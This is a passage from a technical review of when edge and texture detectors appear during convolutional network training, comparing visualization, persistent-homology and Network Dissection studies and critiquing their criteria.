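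Curve detectors were a good test because earlier researchers had studied them in detail. Each curve-detecting unit in the fifth layer prefers curves facing a certain way, and the known units left gaps at some orientations. When Gorton presented synthetic curves at many angles, some of the new features matched the known units and others filled gaps, so counting only units would have missed some curve detectors.

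The autoencoders also split up units with mixed responses. One fifth-layer unit, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, separated mainly into two features for single curves and one that still responded to both. As Gorton raised the penalty that keeps the number of active features small, the double-curve feature weakened and the other two grew stronger, which suggests that the double curve was partly a product of the method. Earlier researchers had been unable to classify one second-layer unit, so a survey of units would not have counted it as an edge detector. It separated into features for brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabors.

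Gorton presents these results as early examples and does not claim to have shown systematically how common they are. They still affect the dating of detectors, because an edge feature could exist as a combination of units before any single unit becomes selective, and a measure based on single units would then date the feature too late. Persistent homology looks for loops and other shapes in the whole cloud of filters, so it does not score units one by one.

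Sparse autoencoders are harder to use across checkpoints than on a finished network. A new autoencoder trained at each checkpoint learns a new dictionary, so a feature may seem to appear only because the dictionary changed. Mohan and colleagues use autoencoder features to compare finished transformers, but they use ordinary neurons to follow training, since these keep their identity from one checkpoint to the next.

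## When do edge filters appear in the first layers?

Researchers have tried to determine when edge filters appear in the first layer in two ways. Some visualize what individual units respond to at several points in training and judge the images by eye. Others pool thousands of filters from many networks, plot each filter as a point, and test whether the points form a ring containing edges of every orientation. The images are too widely spaced in training to give a more precise date than the first few epochs. The ring studies use more closely spaced checkpoints, but their dates for the first layer on CIFAR-10 range from 200 to 11,100 steps, largely because they use different criteria for what counts as a ring.

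### Pictures taken during training

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained an eight-layer classifier on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs for 70 epochs. They examined a random selection of units from each layer at epochs 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 64. For each unit, they found the training image that activated it most strongly, then traced that activation back to the pixels that caused it.

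To trace an activation, Zeiler and Fergus set all the others in its layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse. Max pooling can't be reversed exactly because it keeps only the largest value in each small region, so they recorded where each largest value had been and put it back there. They then set negative values to zero and applied the filters in reverse, which spreads each value over the patch it came from in proportion to the filter's weights. Repeating these steps layer by layer produces a picture.

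The lower layers settled within a few epochs, while the upper ones developed only after 40 to 50. The method's main weakness is that each picture shows only a unit's strongest activation. If a third-layer unit responds to a mesh with 10.0 and to printed text with 9.9, a tiny change in the weights can reverse the order, and the picture then jumps from mesh to text although the unit has hardly changed. Zeiler and Fergus note that this causes the sudden jumps in their pictures. The pictures can also miss real changes, because the same image can remain the strongest while the unit's responses to other images change. For the finished network, they reduced the problem by showing the nine strongest activations per unit, but they did not do this for the earlier epochs.

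This weakness mostly doesn't affect the first layer. An activation there passes back through only one filter, so the picture shows that filter, brighter or darker, regardless of which image activated it most. The time between pictures is a more serious limit for the first layer. The first picture comes after one epoch, about 10,000 steps at 128 images per step, and edge filters could have formed at any point before then. There is also no picture of the untrained network for comparison, and "settled" describes when the filters stopped changing, not when they became edge detectors.

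Zeiler and Fergus also adjusted the first layer until its filters looked better. They started from AlexNet, whose first-layer filters were mostly very coarse or very fine. They replaced its 11×11 filters with 7×7 ones and moved them two pixels at a time instead of four, which gave more distinctive filters and fewer dead ones. A few filters also came to dominate the layer during training, which they prevented by shrinking any filter whose weights grew past a fixed size. Without these changes, the first layer might have settled at a different time.

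In *Visualization of Feature Evolution During Convolutional Neural Network Training*, Punjabi and Katsaggelos (2017) trained VGG-16 on 4,800 photographs to tell apart tree frogs, flamingos, pool tables and hamburgers. At nine points between epochs 1 and 23, they generated a picture for a category by starting from an image and repeatedly changing its pixels to raise that category's score. By epoch 4, when accuracy was 83%, the tree-frog picture consisted of green lines and the pool-table picture had a prominent horizontal line.

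Lines in such an image are weak evidence about the first layer, because Punjabi and Katsaggelos visualized only the four category outputs. A network can give a line a high score even if its first-layer filters are blurred or random, because later layers can combine them. The pictures show that the network as a whole had become sensitive to lines by epoch 4, but not which layer was responsible.

Other work describes edge filters without reporting when they appeared. *Emergence of Lie Symmetries in Functional Architectures Learned by CNNs* describes a network with an extra input stage modelled on the pathway from the eye to V1. Its learned filters had fairly evenly spaced orientations, and some were shaped like edges and others like lines. Bertoni and colleagues examined these filters only after training, which had two stages of up to 800 epochs each.

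In *Understanding Learning Dynamics of Neural Representations via Feature Visualization at Scale*, Kuntala, Sharma and colleagues (2023) followed a self-supervised network through training. They used SimCLR, which trains a network without labels to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph. They generated more than a million preferred images for the network's units. When the alterations included random colour changes, high-level features kept diversifying throughout training. Without colour changes, low-level features were more diverse and high-level ones developed less. The training recipe therefore affects low-level features in this network, but their diversity doesn't show when they first appeared, and the result may not carry over to classifiers trained with labels.

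### How edge filters form a ring

The second method tests a population of filters all at once. Each 3×3 spatial filter consists of nine numbers, so it is a point in nine-dimensional space. The analyst subtracts the mean of the nine numbers from each one, then rescales the results so that their squares add up to 1. This places every filter on a sphere of radius 1 and removes differences in brightness and scale, leaving only each filter's pattern.

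Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson (2018), in *Topological Approaches to Deep Learning*, describe an ideal edge filter at angle θ with a short formula, in which x and y run from −1 to 1 across the grid:

```
f(x, y) = x · cos θ + y · sin θ

θ = 0°            θ = 45°                θ = 90°
-1   0   1         0.0   0.7   1.4        1   1   1
-1   0   1        -0.7   0.0   0.7        0   0   0
-1   0   1        -1.4  -0.7   0.0       -1  -1  -1
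```

As θ increases, the edge rotates. At 180° it is the same edge with light and dark swapped, and at 360° it returns to its original position. The squares of the nine weights add up to 6 at every angle, so after rescaling, the filters form a circle of radius 1, called the primary circle. This circle lies in the plane of the two oriented gradients, so every filter on it has an edge share of 100%.

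The analyst uses persistent homology to detect a circle in nine dimensions, where nobody can see it directly. This method links any two points closer than a distance r, and fills in a triangle once all three of its corners are linked. As r increases, a loop appears when a chain of links closes around an empty space, and disappears when triangles cover that space. The difference between these two values of r is the loop's lifetime, which a barcode shows as a bar. Scattered points produce many short bars, while a real ring produces a long one.

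For example, twelve ideal edge filters at intervals of 30° have neighbours 0.52 apart, so the loop appears at r = 0.52. It disappears at r = 1.73, when filters 120° apart link up and their triangles cover the centre. Its lifetime is therefore 1.21. Adding more orientations moves the loop's appearance closer to r = 0 and barely changes when it disappears, so the lifetime approaches 1.73, the value for a gapless ring.

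A few stray filters in the middle of the ring could close the hole early, so the analyst first removes isolated points. To do this, the analyst measures the distance from each point to its k-th nearest neighbour and keeps only a chosen fraction of points with the smallest distances. Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson consider this step crucial because very few outliers can otherwise change the result drastically.

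The density filter's settings can also change the answer. Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson describe an earlier study of 3×3 patches from photographs, which gave the primary circle its name. When the researchers in that study kept the densest 30% of high-contrast patches with k = 300, they found one loop, made of edges at every orientation. With k = 15, they found five loops in the same data. These came from the primary circle and two secondary circles, each of which crosses the primary circle at two points.

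A secondary circle keeps the orientation fixed, either vertical or horizontal, while the pattern changes from an edge to a line, then to the reversed edge and the reversed line. It can produce as long a bar as the primary circle. A long bar is therefore evidence of a loop, but the analyst has to look at the loop's filters to find out whether they are rotating edges.

### A ring that appears, breaks and returns

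Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018), in *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, were the first to track the ring during training. They trained 60 small networks, each with 64 filters in the first convolutional layer and 32 in the second, on colour photographs from CIFAR-10. Pooling the filters across networks gave 11,520 points for the first layer. Each training step used 124 images, so an epoch took about 403 steps.

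The ring appeared in the first layer at 300 steps, less than one epoch into training. It broke apart at 500 steps and was back at 1,500 with extra structure inside it. In the second layer it appeared at 1,000 steps. After 100,000 steps, when the networks were 81% accurate, a barcode confirmed one long-lasting loop in the first layer. The ring also appeared in the red, green and blue filters separately.

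Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson read the dates by eye from graphs made with a method called Mapper, not from barcodes. The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) also identifies Mapper as their main tool. Here Mapper projects the points onto the two directions in which they vary most, divides the projection into overlapping bins, and groups nearby points within each bin. Each group becomes a dot, coloured by how many points it contains, and a line joins any two dots that share a point. In their graphs of trained networks, Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson added small pictures of the average filter next to some of the dots, so readers can check that the ring in those graphs consists of edges.

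The timings reported for a second set of runs depend heavily on how one interprets the results. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson repeated the experiment with 100 networks trained on greyscale versions of the same photographs. They report that the first-layer ring appears at 400 steps and breaks apart at 500, and that the second-layer ring begins to appear at 2,000. In the companion paper by Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson, which describes the results of the same project, the first-layer greyscale ring is recognisable at 200 steps, lasts until roughly 900 and then degrades, while the second-layer ring begins to appear at 1,000 or 2,000.

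This difference is understandable because most of these graphs have no hole in the middle. Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson call them "carpets" and explain that their overall shape reflects how Mapper projects the points. To find the ring, the reader has to use the colours to judge whether the most heavily populated dots form a closed loop.

In both accounts, however, the greyscale ring did not last. After 70,000 steps, Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson found five clusters of filters in the first layer and no significant primary circle. In networks with only one convolutional layer, some of the clusters consisted of horizontal and vertical lines. The companion paper reports that the filters moved towards patterns like those on the secondary circles. This drift from edges to lines is plausible because, in the simplified linear network that Chowers and Weiss analysed, the first layer is sensitive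 to coarse patterns first and to finer ones later, and on a 3×3 grid a line is a finer pattern than an edge.

The drift might also explain part of the apparent break at 500 steps. Mapper projects onto the two directions of greatest variation. If lines began to account for much of the variation, the projection would no longer align with the ring, which could then look broken even though most of its edge filters were still there. But the break appears at the same step in both the colour and greyscale runs, which suggests that something in the networks did change around then.

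Indirect evidence suggests that networks spend part of their early training building edge filters. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson gave some networks the outputs of 64 ready-made edge filters as extra inputs. These networks trained about twice as fast on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and 3.5 times as fast on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Ready-made random filters helped less, so the gain didn't come only from having more inputs. The experiment shows that edge filters are useful early in training, but not at which step an ordinary network acquires them.

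The ring test needs far more filters than the first layer of one network contains. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson found that the 192 spatial filters in VGG-16's first layer were too few to reveal any significant structure. They found the ring in layers 2 to 12 of the same trained network, which have thousands of spatial filters. The best evidence for a ring in VGG-16 therefore comes from the layers between the first, where people can see edge filters directly, and the last.

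### A stricter criterion and a much later date

Gutiérrez-del-Pozo, Rucco and Paluzo-Hidalgo (2026), in *Persistent Entropy as a Detector of Phase Transitions*, aimed to replace judgement by eye with a calculation. Using the same small architectures, they trained 100 networks on MNIST for 10,000 steps and 60 on colour CIFAR-10 for 20,000 steps. They saved the filters every 100 steps, pooled them across networks, applied a density filter and computed a barcode for each layer at each saved step.

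Their measure, persistent entropy, describes how evenly the total lifetime is spread across the bars. If pᵢ is the share of the total that belongs to bar i, the entropy is:

```
PE = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ
```

A single bar gives an entropy of 0, two equal bars give 0.69, and forty equal bars give 3.69. So entropy falls when a noisy barcode with many similar bars becomes one with a few dominant bars.

Two definitions make it possible to date this. A barcode is dispersed if at least m bars each hold a share of c or more, and condensed if the k longest bars together hold a share of more than 1 − c. Barcodes that meet neither condition are unlabelled. A program tries many values of c, m and k, and favours those that guarantee a large entropy difference between the two states and leave few barcodes unlabelled.

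On MNIST, the first layer was dispersed up to step 100 and condensed after step 500, or about one epoch. The barcode entropy was zero for a while, meaning that a single bar remained, and later stabilised near 0.5. Two bars with shares of about 80% and 20% would produce that value, and the barcodes show a second loop from step 6,000 onward.

On CIFAR-10, the first layer was dispersed until about step 500 but did not become condensed until step 11,100, after more than 27 epochs. The second layer was condensed from step 1,200 to step 5,700, after which most of its barcodes met neither condition. By this criterion, the second layer condensed almost 10,000 steps before the first, the reverse of the order the depth claim predicts.

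| Study | Data | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson | CIFAR-10, colour | Ring at 300, broken at 500, back at 1,500 | Ring at 1,000 |
| Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson | CIFAR-10, greyscale | Ring at 400, broken at 500 | Ring begins to appear at 2,000 |
| Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson | CIFAR-10, greyscale | Ring from 200 to about 900 | Ring begins to appear at 1,000 or 2,000 |
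| Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues | MNIST | Condensed after 500 | Condensed until 500, mostly dispersed after 3,000 |
| Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues | CIFAR-10, colour | Condensed from 11,100 | Condensed from 1,200 to 5,700 |

In the first layer, the change took about 400 steps on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, more than 10,000 steps separate the dispersed state from the condensed one, over half of the run. Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues conclude that the ring forms through a sharp phase transition, which fits the MNIST result but not the CIFAR-10 one. They also describe the structures in the CIFAR-10 barcodes as emerging gradually.

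They also report that the entropy difference between the two states was never smaller than the minimum their theorem predicts. This result was guaranteed, because the theorem proves that any barcode meeting the first definition has higher entropy than any barcode meeting the second, by at least that minimum. The agreement confirms that the program works but adds no evidence that a transition took place.

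### Why the CIFAR-10 dates differ

The two studies agree well on the timing for the second layer on CIFAR-10, with a ring at 1,000 steps in one and a condensed barcode from 1,200 in the other, but their times for the first layer differ by a factor of 37. Both used the same architecture, the same photographs and 60 networks, so most of the difference probably comes from how they measured the ring.

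The requirement for the condensed state is very strict. Before calculating the entropy, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues discard bars shorter than a cut-off, which was 0.13 for the first layer on CIFAR-10. Their program then set k = 3 and c = 0.009, so the three longest bars had to hold more than 99.1% of the total lifetime. No two points on the sphere are more than 2 apart, so no bar can be longer than 2, and the three longest total at most 6. If any other bars remain, they therefore hold at least 0.13/6.13, or 2.1%, of the total lifetime, and the barcode fails.

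A first layer counts as "condensed" when no more than three loops have lifetimes above 0.13. A layer with one loop of lifetime 1.2 and three of 0.14 would not count, although most people would say it contained a clear ring. The layer met this criterion at 11,100 steps because nearly all the other loops had shrunk below the cut-off by then, but the ring itself could have formed thousands of steps earlier. For MNIST, the same calculation allows no more than two loops with lifetimes above 0.15.

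This makes the dates depend directly on the cut-off, and a higher cut-off would give earlier dates. Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues used 0.15 and 0.10 for the two MNIST layers and 0.13 for both CIFAR-10 layers. They chose 0.15 because it clearly separated relevant bars from negligible ones. After inspecting the barcodes, they also capped k for the first layer at 2 on MNIST and 3 on CIFAR-10. They don't report how far the dates move when the cut-offs change.

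The dispersed state on CIFAR-10 ends at about 500 steps, which looks like a better match for the ring that Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson saw at 300, but this date also depends on a setting. Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues required the dispersed state to cover more than 2% of the roughly 200 saved steps, or at least five, so that the program wouldn't choose an almost empty one. A stretch from 0 to just under 500 covers about five saved steps, so the program may have ended the state there because that was the shortest stretch allowed, not because the filters changed.

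Differences in definition probably don't account for the whole gap. Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues also looked at the CIFAR-10 barcodes directly, and found only a few moderately long bars among many short ones early in training. One loop clearly dominated only from around step 10,000. A complete ring at 300 steps should have produced a long bar even in a noisy barcode, unless the density filter removed part of the ring or left enough stray points to fill the hole, either of which is possible. The filter kept the densest 14% of the points. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson had used the same settings on networks trained for 100,000 steps, but they made their early Mapper graphs of the first layer without a density filter.

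The most cautious reading is that many first-layer filters became edge-like within the first few hundred steps, while a clean ring with little else around it took far longer. "Ring" can mean that edges are among the most common patterns, or that almost all the common patterns are edges. The weaker sense is enough to claim that edge detectors have appeared.

The lifetime of the longest bar would be a more direct measure, because it does not depend on how many short bars surround it. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson plotted this lifetime during training for MNIST and SVHN, and it reached 1.10 and 1.27 respectively after 40,000 steps. They present the curves as evidence that a stronger ring goes with higher accuracy. But any quantity that rises during training will correlate with accuracy, so the curves are more useful for showing when the ring appears than for explaining what it does. Neither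 study plots this lifetime for CIFAR-10, where the dates for the ring conflict.

### MNIST and CIFAR-10 are not a controlled comparison

Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues attribute the later appearance of edge filters on CIFAR-10 to the dataset's greater complexity, since it contains colour photographs instead of handwritten digits. This may be right, but the images were not the only difference. They trained the MNIST networks with the Adam optimiser and the CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary gradient descent with momentum, and used weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, only on CIFAR-10. The pooling and normalisation steps also differ, as do the share of filters kept, the cut-off and the cap on k. Training one of the networks with the other's optimiser would help show how much of the delay comes from the images.

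They also argue that the ring on CIFAR-10 can't simply be a by-product of learning to classify, because it formed well after accuracy had levelled off. But the two events were closer together than this suggests. They report that accuracy rose during approximately the first 10,000 steps and that the condensed state began at step 11,100. The start of the condensed state depends so much on the cut-off that the order of the two events is uncertain.

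Even the finished networks differ between the two studies. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson found one ring in the first layer on MNIST after 40,000 steps. The later study used the same architecture and density filter but found two loops between 6,000 and 10,000 steps. The second loop may be temporary, or a detail of the training set-up may have caused it. Either way, the number of loops at one checkpoint does not reliably predict the number at the end of training.

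### A ring in the pool may not be a ring in each network

Both studies merge the filters of 60 or 100 networks before they look for a ring, so filters from one network can fill a gap in another. If each network learned edges at only two or three orientations, and these varied between networks, the merged filters would contain a complete ring even though no single network did.

Pooling also hides differences in timing. If half the networks formed edge filters at step 300 and the other half at step 3,000, the pool could contain a ring at step 300 and show nothing unusual at step 3,000. The timing claim requires onset dates to agree across seeds, and a single pooled barcode per step can't test that. Dividing the 60 networks into several groups and dating the ring in each would be a simple improvement, though groups that were too small would have too few filters, like VGG-16's first layer.

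The ring is also an imperfect measure of edge detectors because each colour filter is split into its three channels. A unit with a vertical edge in its red channel and a horizontal edge in its green channel adds two points to the ring, but it may have no clear preferred orientation for a grey edge. The share of units that detect edges could therefore be lower than the share of spatial filters that look like edges.

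Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues identify the loops from barcodes alone and don't test whether the filters along them are edges. It is reasonable to assume they are for the first layer on MNIST, because Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson found rotating edges there. The assumption is less safe for the second loop that appears at step 6,000, or for the two that remain at the end on CIFAR-10. Measuring the share of edge filters on each loop and comparing it with the 25% expected by chance would show whether the assumption holds.

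### A second layer that starts out condensed

In their 2026 study, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues class the second layer on MNIST as condensed from the start of training until step 500, and as mostly dispersed after step 3,000. This is the study's strangest result. Taken literally, it means that the filters were organised around a few loops when they were still nearly random, and that training destroyed this order.

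The CIFAR-10 networks make that hard to believe. Their second layers have the same shape as those of the MNIST networks, with 2,048 spatial filters of size 3×3 in each network, and rescaling removes any difference in the size of the starting weights. If both sets of networks started from ordinary random weights, their second layers should have looked almost the same at first. But the MNIST barcodes had at most four bars longer than 0.10, while the CIFAR-10 barcodes had at least 245 longer than 0.13.

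One possible explanation is that the MNIST filters were no longer random when the researchers first saved them, at step 100. At the settings they used, Adam can move a weight by about 0.001 per step, or 0.1 over 100 steps, which may be more than the weight's starting value. Another possible explanation is that the criterion doesn't measure organisation reliably. Persistent entropy ignores the absolute length of the bars, so a barcode whose only remaining bar has length 0.11 gets the same score of zero as the barcode of a perfect ring. If nearly all the loops in a cloud are short, the cut-off can remove all but a few of them and make the cloud look condensed.

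A barcode for the untrained network would distinguish between these explanations, and the randomness test in *CNN Filter DB* would also help. The test measures how evenly the variation among filters is spread over the nine possible principal components, using the same entropy formula but with logarithms to base 10. A large set of random 3×3 filters scores close to the maximum of 0.95, whereas a perfect primary circle needs only two components and scores 0.30. If a second layer scored near the maximum but its barcode counted as condensed, the condensed label would be a false positive. Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could retrain these small networks and add both checks, starting at step 0.

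## Do texture detectors appear after edge detectors?

No known study dates the appearance of both edge and texture detectors in the same training run using measures that distinguish them. The argument that edge detectors appear first is based on the network's structure, since texture detectors combine the outputs of filters in earlier layers. Several studies have tracked texture during training, but their results conflict on whether it increases or decreases, and most of their measures could count an edge filter as a texture detector.

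### Why edges might have to come first

A unit in the second or third layer receives only the outputs of earlier filters, many of which detect edges in a trained network. In a cross-hatched surface, for example, horizontal and vertical lines meet at the same places. Suppose that a horizontal and a vertical edge filter both output 10 at the same quarter of positions on this surface, and 0 everywhere else. Suppose also that in noise with the same frequency content, each filter still outputs 10 at a quarter of positions, but independently of the other, so both respond at only one position in sixteen. A second-layer unit adds the two outputs, subtracts 12 and sets negative results to zero. It outputs 8 where both filters respond and 0 elsewhere, so it responds at four times as many positions on the cross-hatched surface as in the noise.

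| | Average on texture | Average on noise | Modulation index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either edge filter | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Second-layer unit | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The unit that combines the two edge filters can distinguish the texture from the noise, although neither filter can do so alone. Real noise would spread the filters' outputs more evenly, which would change the numbers, but distinguishing the two would still require combining the filters.

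The visual cortex has a similar arrangement. Area V2, which responds more to textures than to matched noise, receives most of its input from V1, as *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* notes. *Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically Identified Large-Scale V1 Inputs* describes model V2 cells that only add up the responses of model V1 cells. In tests with 97 texture families, these sums alone could produce texture sensitivity.

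This result also weakens the case for a long delay between edge and texture detectors. If adding up edge responses is enough to detect texture, the second layer needs little training of its own, and texture sensitivity could appear almost as soon as the edge filters do.

### Why they might not

The unit in the example detects coincidences, so it would work equally well with any two filters whose outputs coincide more often in the texture than in the noise, even if neither detects edges. Random filters could meet this condition, and some respond most strongly to one orientation by chance.

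*Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) found that shallow untrained networks model natural textures surprisingly well. The networks' responses to two patches of the same texture were consistently more alike than their responses to patches of different textures. Images generated to match the networks' responses to a texture sometimes looked as good as those from the best methods of the time, which relied on deep trained networks. A layer can therefore carry a lot of information about texture before training starts, although this doesn't mean any single unit is a texture detector.

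Texture detectors also needn't wait for finished edge filters, since training adjusts all the layers at once.

### Where texture sensitivity sits in a trained network

The best evidence on where texture detectors are located in a network comes from *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures* (Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz, 2018), an earlier version of their 2020 paper. They compared the first two layers of AlexNet with recordings from 102 V1 neurons and 103 V2 neurons in macaque monkeys. To make the samples similar in size, they repeatedly drew 103 units at random from a layer and averaged their modulation indices. The average was −0.04 in the first layer and 0.18 in the second, compared with about 0.00 in V1 and 0.12 in V2.

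They then replaced trained weights with random ones:

| First layer | Second layer | Index in first layer | Index in second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| Trained | Random | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| Random | Random | −0.02 | 0.01 |

Random filters can work well as texture models even though the average index in the random network is near zero. Some random units may respond more strongly to textures and others to noise, so their indices cancel in the average, while the layer as a whole still distinguishes one texture from another.

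The middle row is the most informative about order. Training only the first layer raised the index in a random second layer from 0.01 to 0.05, about a quarter of the total gain. If the same happens during training, texture sensitivity in the second layer will start to rise as soon as the first layer improves, even before the second layer has learned anything. Texture detectors would then be dated to the same period as edge detectors with an onset threshold of 0.03, but to a later period with a threshold of 0.10.

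These numbers come from a fully trained network with some of its weights replaced, so they can't show what happened at any training step. The random weights ranged from −1 to 1, a much wider range than AlexNet's usual starting weights, so the last row only approximates an untrained baseline. The trained first layer also contains colour detectors, so the gain to 0.05 isn't necessarily due to edge detectors.

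The layer where texture sensitivity appears depends on the architecture. Laskar and colleagues selected 103 units whose average responses to the 15 texture families best matched those of V2, then measured the mismatch on images not used in the selection. In AlexNet, the mismatch fell from 0.63 in the first layer to 0.22 in the second. In VGG-16, it was 0.63, 0.42 and 0.15 in the first three layers, so the largest improvement came one layer later. VGG-16's early units have smaller receptive fields, and a unit that covers only a few pixels can't detect a pattern that repeats over a larger area.

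In AlexNet's second layer, the match to V2 began to develop after the rectifier, and pooling then improved it most. Neither operation has weights to train, which is another reason to expect some of the texture sensitivity to appear soon after the first layer has useful filters.

### Do units start as texture detectors and become object detectors?

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced an automatic way to label units. They assembled a collection of images, called Broden, in which people had marked objects, parts, scenes, materials and 47 kinds of texture, and a program had marked colours. For each unit, the method finds the places where its activation is in the top 0.5% across the whole collection. It then compares this active region with the region marked for each concept:

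```
IoU = area in both regions / area in either region
```

A unit counts as a detector if its best score, called intersection over union, exceeds 0.04, and it takes the label of that concept.

In trained AlexNets, colour and texture labels dominated the first two layers, while the fifth had more detectors for objects and parts. Bau and colleagues tracked only the fifth layer during training, in an AlexNet that classified scenes. Object and part detectors began to emerge there after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each, or just over one epoch. Bau and colleagues found no evidence that units switched categories during training, for example from textures to objects.

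The same group's follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), tracked six units individually. One was detecting snowy mountains by step 2,446. Two others detected roads before switching to cars and aeroplanes. This shows that units can change what they detect, but these two switched from one object to another, not from edges to textures.

Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Concept-Monitor*, reached a different conclusion with ResNet-18, an 18-layer network that they also trained to classify scenes. After one epoch, the units in its last block responded to lines, patterns and textures. Object and scene detectors appeared only later in training. *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (2022) gives a similar example from another network, in which a unit first detected dark backgrounds, then circles with a dark centre, and finally heads with a dark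 eye.

The labelling method probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Khan and colleagues report consistent results when they labelled the units with Network Dissection. Timing may explain some of it. They trained on 365,000 images in batches of 256, so their first checkpoint came after about 1,400 steps, well before object detectors began to emerge in AlexNet at 10,000 steps. The units could have passed through a brief texture phase in both networks, or ResNet-18 could develop differently.

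Neither result places edges before textures. Broden has no category for edges, and its texture categories include "lined" and "striped". Its texture labels also cover whole images, so a unit can easily qualify as a texture detector. To exceed 0.04, a unit must be active over more than 4% of the area of the images with that texture. Since every unit is active over 0.5% of the whole collection, it must respond just over eight times as often to the texture as it does on average. A plain vertical edge filter could do that for vertical stripes, and this can't be ruled out without matched noise for comparison.

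Among units that people could interpret, human judges accepted only 26% of the texture labels in AlexNet's first layer and 39% in the fifth. Even an untrained network would probably have some units with texture labels. In a separate experiment, Khan and colleagues set some of a network's weights to zero and reset the rest to their random starting values, and still found units with texture labels. This network was not strictly untrained, because training determined which weights were set to zero.

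### Texture declines by one measure and grows by another

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, followed ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, through 90 epochs of training on ImageNet and saved 18 checkpoints, about one every five epochs. Their test images were photographs repainted with five textures. They paired images that showed the same objects in different textures, and images that showed different objects in the same texture. A unit carries information about texture if its responses to the two images in same-texture pairs are strongly correlated. Correlation between its responses in same-object pairs measures shape information in the same way.

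In the last of the network's five stages, the texture share fell during training and the shape share rose. These shares are too loose a measure to contradict the claim that texture detectors appear after edge detectors, even though, taken literally, they imply that the deep layers were most sensitive to texture at the start, when the edge filters had had the least time to form.

Islam and colleagues used a formula that divides all the units in a layer among shape, texture and a remainder, rather than counting texture detectors. The three shares add up to 100%, so a rise in the shape share can lower the texture share even if no unit has lost sensitivity to texture. The formula can never return zero, so it would assign some units to texture even in a layer that had no information about texture.

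The measure also fails to separate textures from edges. In the finished network, the texture share was highest in the first stage, at 42.2%, and fell to 33.8% in the fifth. By contrast, AlexNet's first layer had no texture sensitivity in the test with matched noise. The results probably differ because a first-layer filter for fine stripes, or for one colour contrast, responds similarly to two images with the same surface pattern, so the measure counts it towards texture.

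Islam and colleagues also trained a small add-on network at each checkpoint to recover object outlines from ResNet-50's last stage. After ten epochs, the add-on scored 77.1, or 97% of the final 79.4, and they conclude that the network learns most shape information in the first few epochs. However, the same kind of add-on scored 58.0 on an untrained ResNet-50, so 89% of the gain from training came in the first ten epochs. This is still fast, but the experiment tests when object outlines can be recovered, not when edge or texture detectors appear.

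The closest recent study is *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025), which also follows ResNet-50 through 90 epochs of training on ImageNet. It looks for texture directions, which are combinations of units, instead of single units that detect textures. To find the direction for each texture in Broden, the method averages a layer's responses to images of that texture, then subtracts the average over those images and a set of random ones combined. A direction's accuracy is how often it tells texture images from random images. The researchers found and tested these directions after every epoch, at the end of each of the network's four blocks.

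Average accuracy rose during training, most sharply when the researchers divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction to the weights, by ten. The early and middle blocks were more likely to learn textures than the last one, and the third block learned the largest share. The texture "wave" ranked first in the first block but 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top throughout.

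Texture declined in one study of ResNet-50 and grew in the other. Both results can be correct, because a smaller share of the units could carry clearer information about texture. The jumps after each cut in the learning rate could also come from existing directions becoming sharper rather than from new detectors forming, since smaller weight updates leave less random variation in the weights.

Schmalwasser and colleagues compared textures with random photographs rather than matched noise, so frequency content alone may distinguish many of the textures from the photographs. They did not measure edges alongside textures, and their first checkpoint came after about 5,000 steps. By then, the first layer could have had edge filters for thousands of steps.

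Other recent work also includes only part of the comparison needed. *NM-Hebb* (2025) finds that 10–15% of filters in the last block of its baseline ResNet-18 networks are texture-selective, but it compares training methods, not checkpoints. Mohan and colleagues measure orientation selectivity across the checkpoints of a vision transformer, included here as a comparison case because it isn't a convolutional network. Compared with an untrained version, its early and middle layers had more orientation-selective units and its deep layers had fewer. They report no texture measure.

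### Texture bias is a different question

A classifier has texture bias if it relies on texture more than shape to classify images. Texture bias is a property of the network's decisions, whereas a texture detector is a unit inside the network. A network can have texture detectors that don't affect its decisions, or it can base its decisions on texture without having a unit dedicated to any particular texture.

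The debate began with a 2018 experiment by Robert Geirhos and colleagues. They made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the surface of a clock. Networks trained on ImageNet tended to classify these images by texture, while people tended to classify them by shape. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) then showed that a network's decisions reveal little about its internal layers. AlexNet's decisions were biased towards texture, but a simple classifier using the output of its convolutional layers identified shape more accurately (77.9%) than texture (65.6%). In ResNet-50, a classifier using the output just before the final pooling step identified texture more accurately (80.9%) than shape (66.2%).

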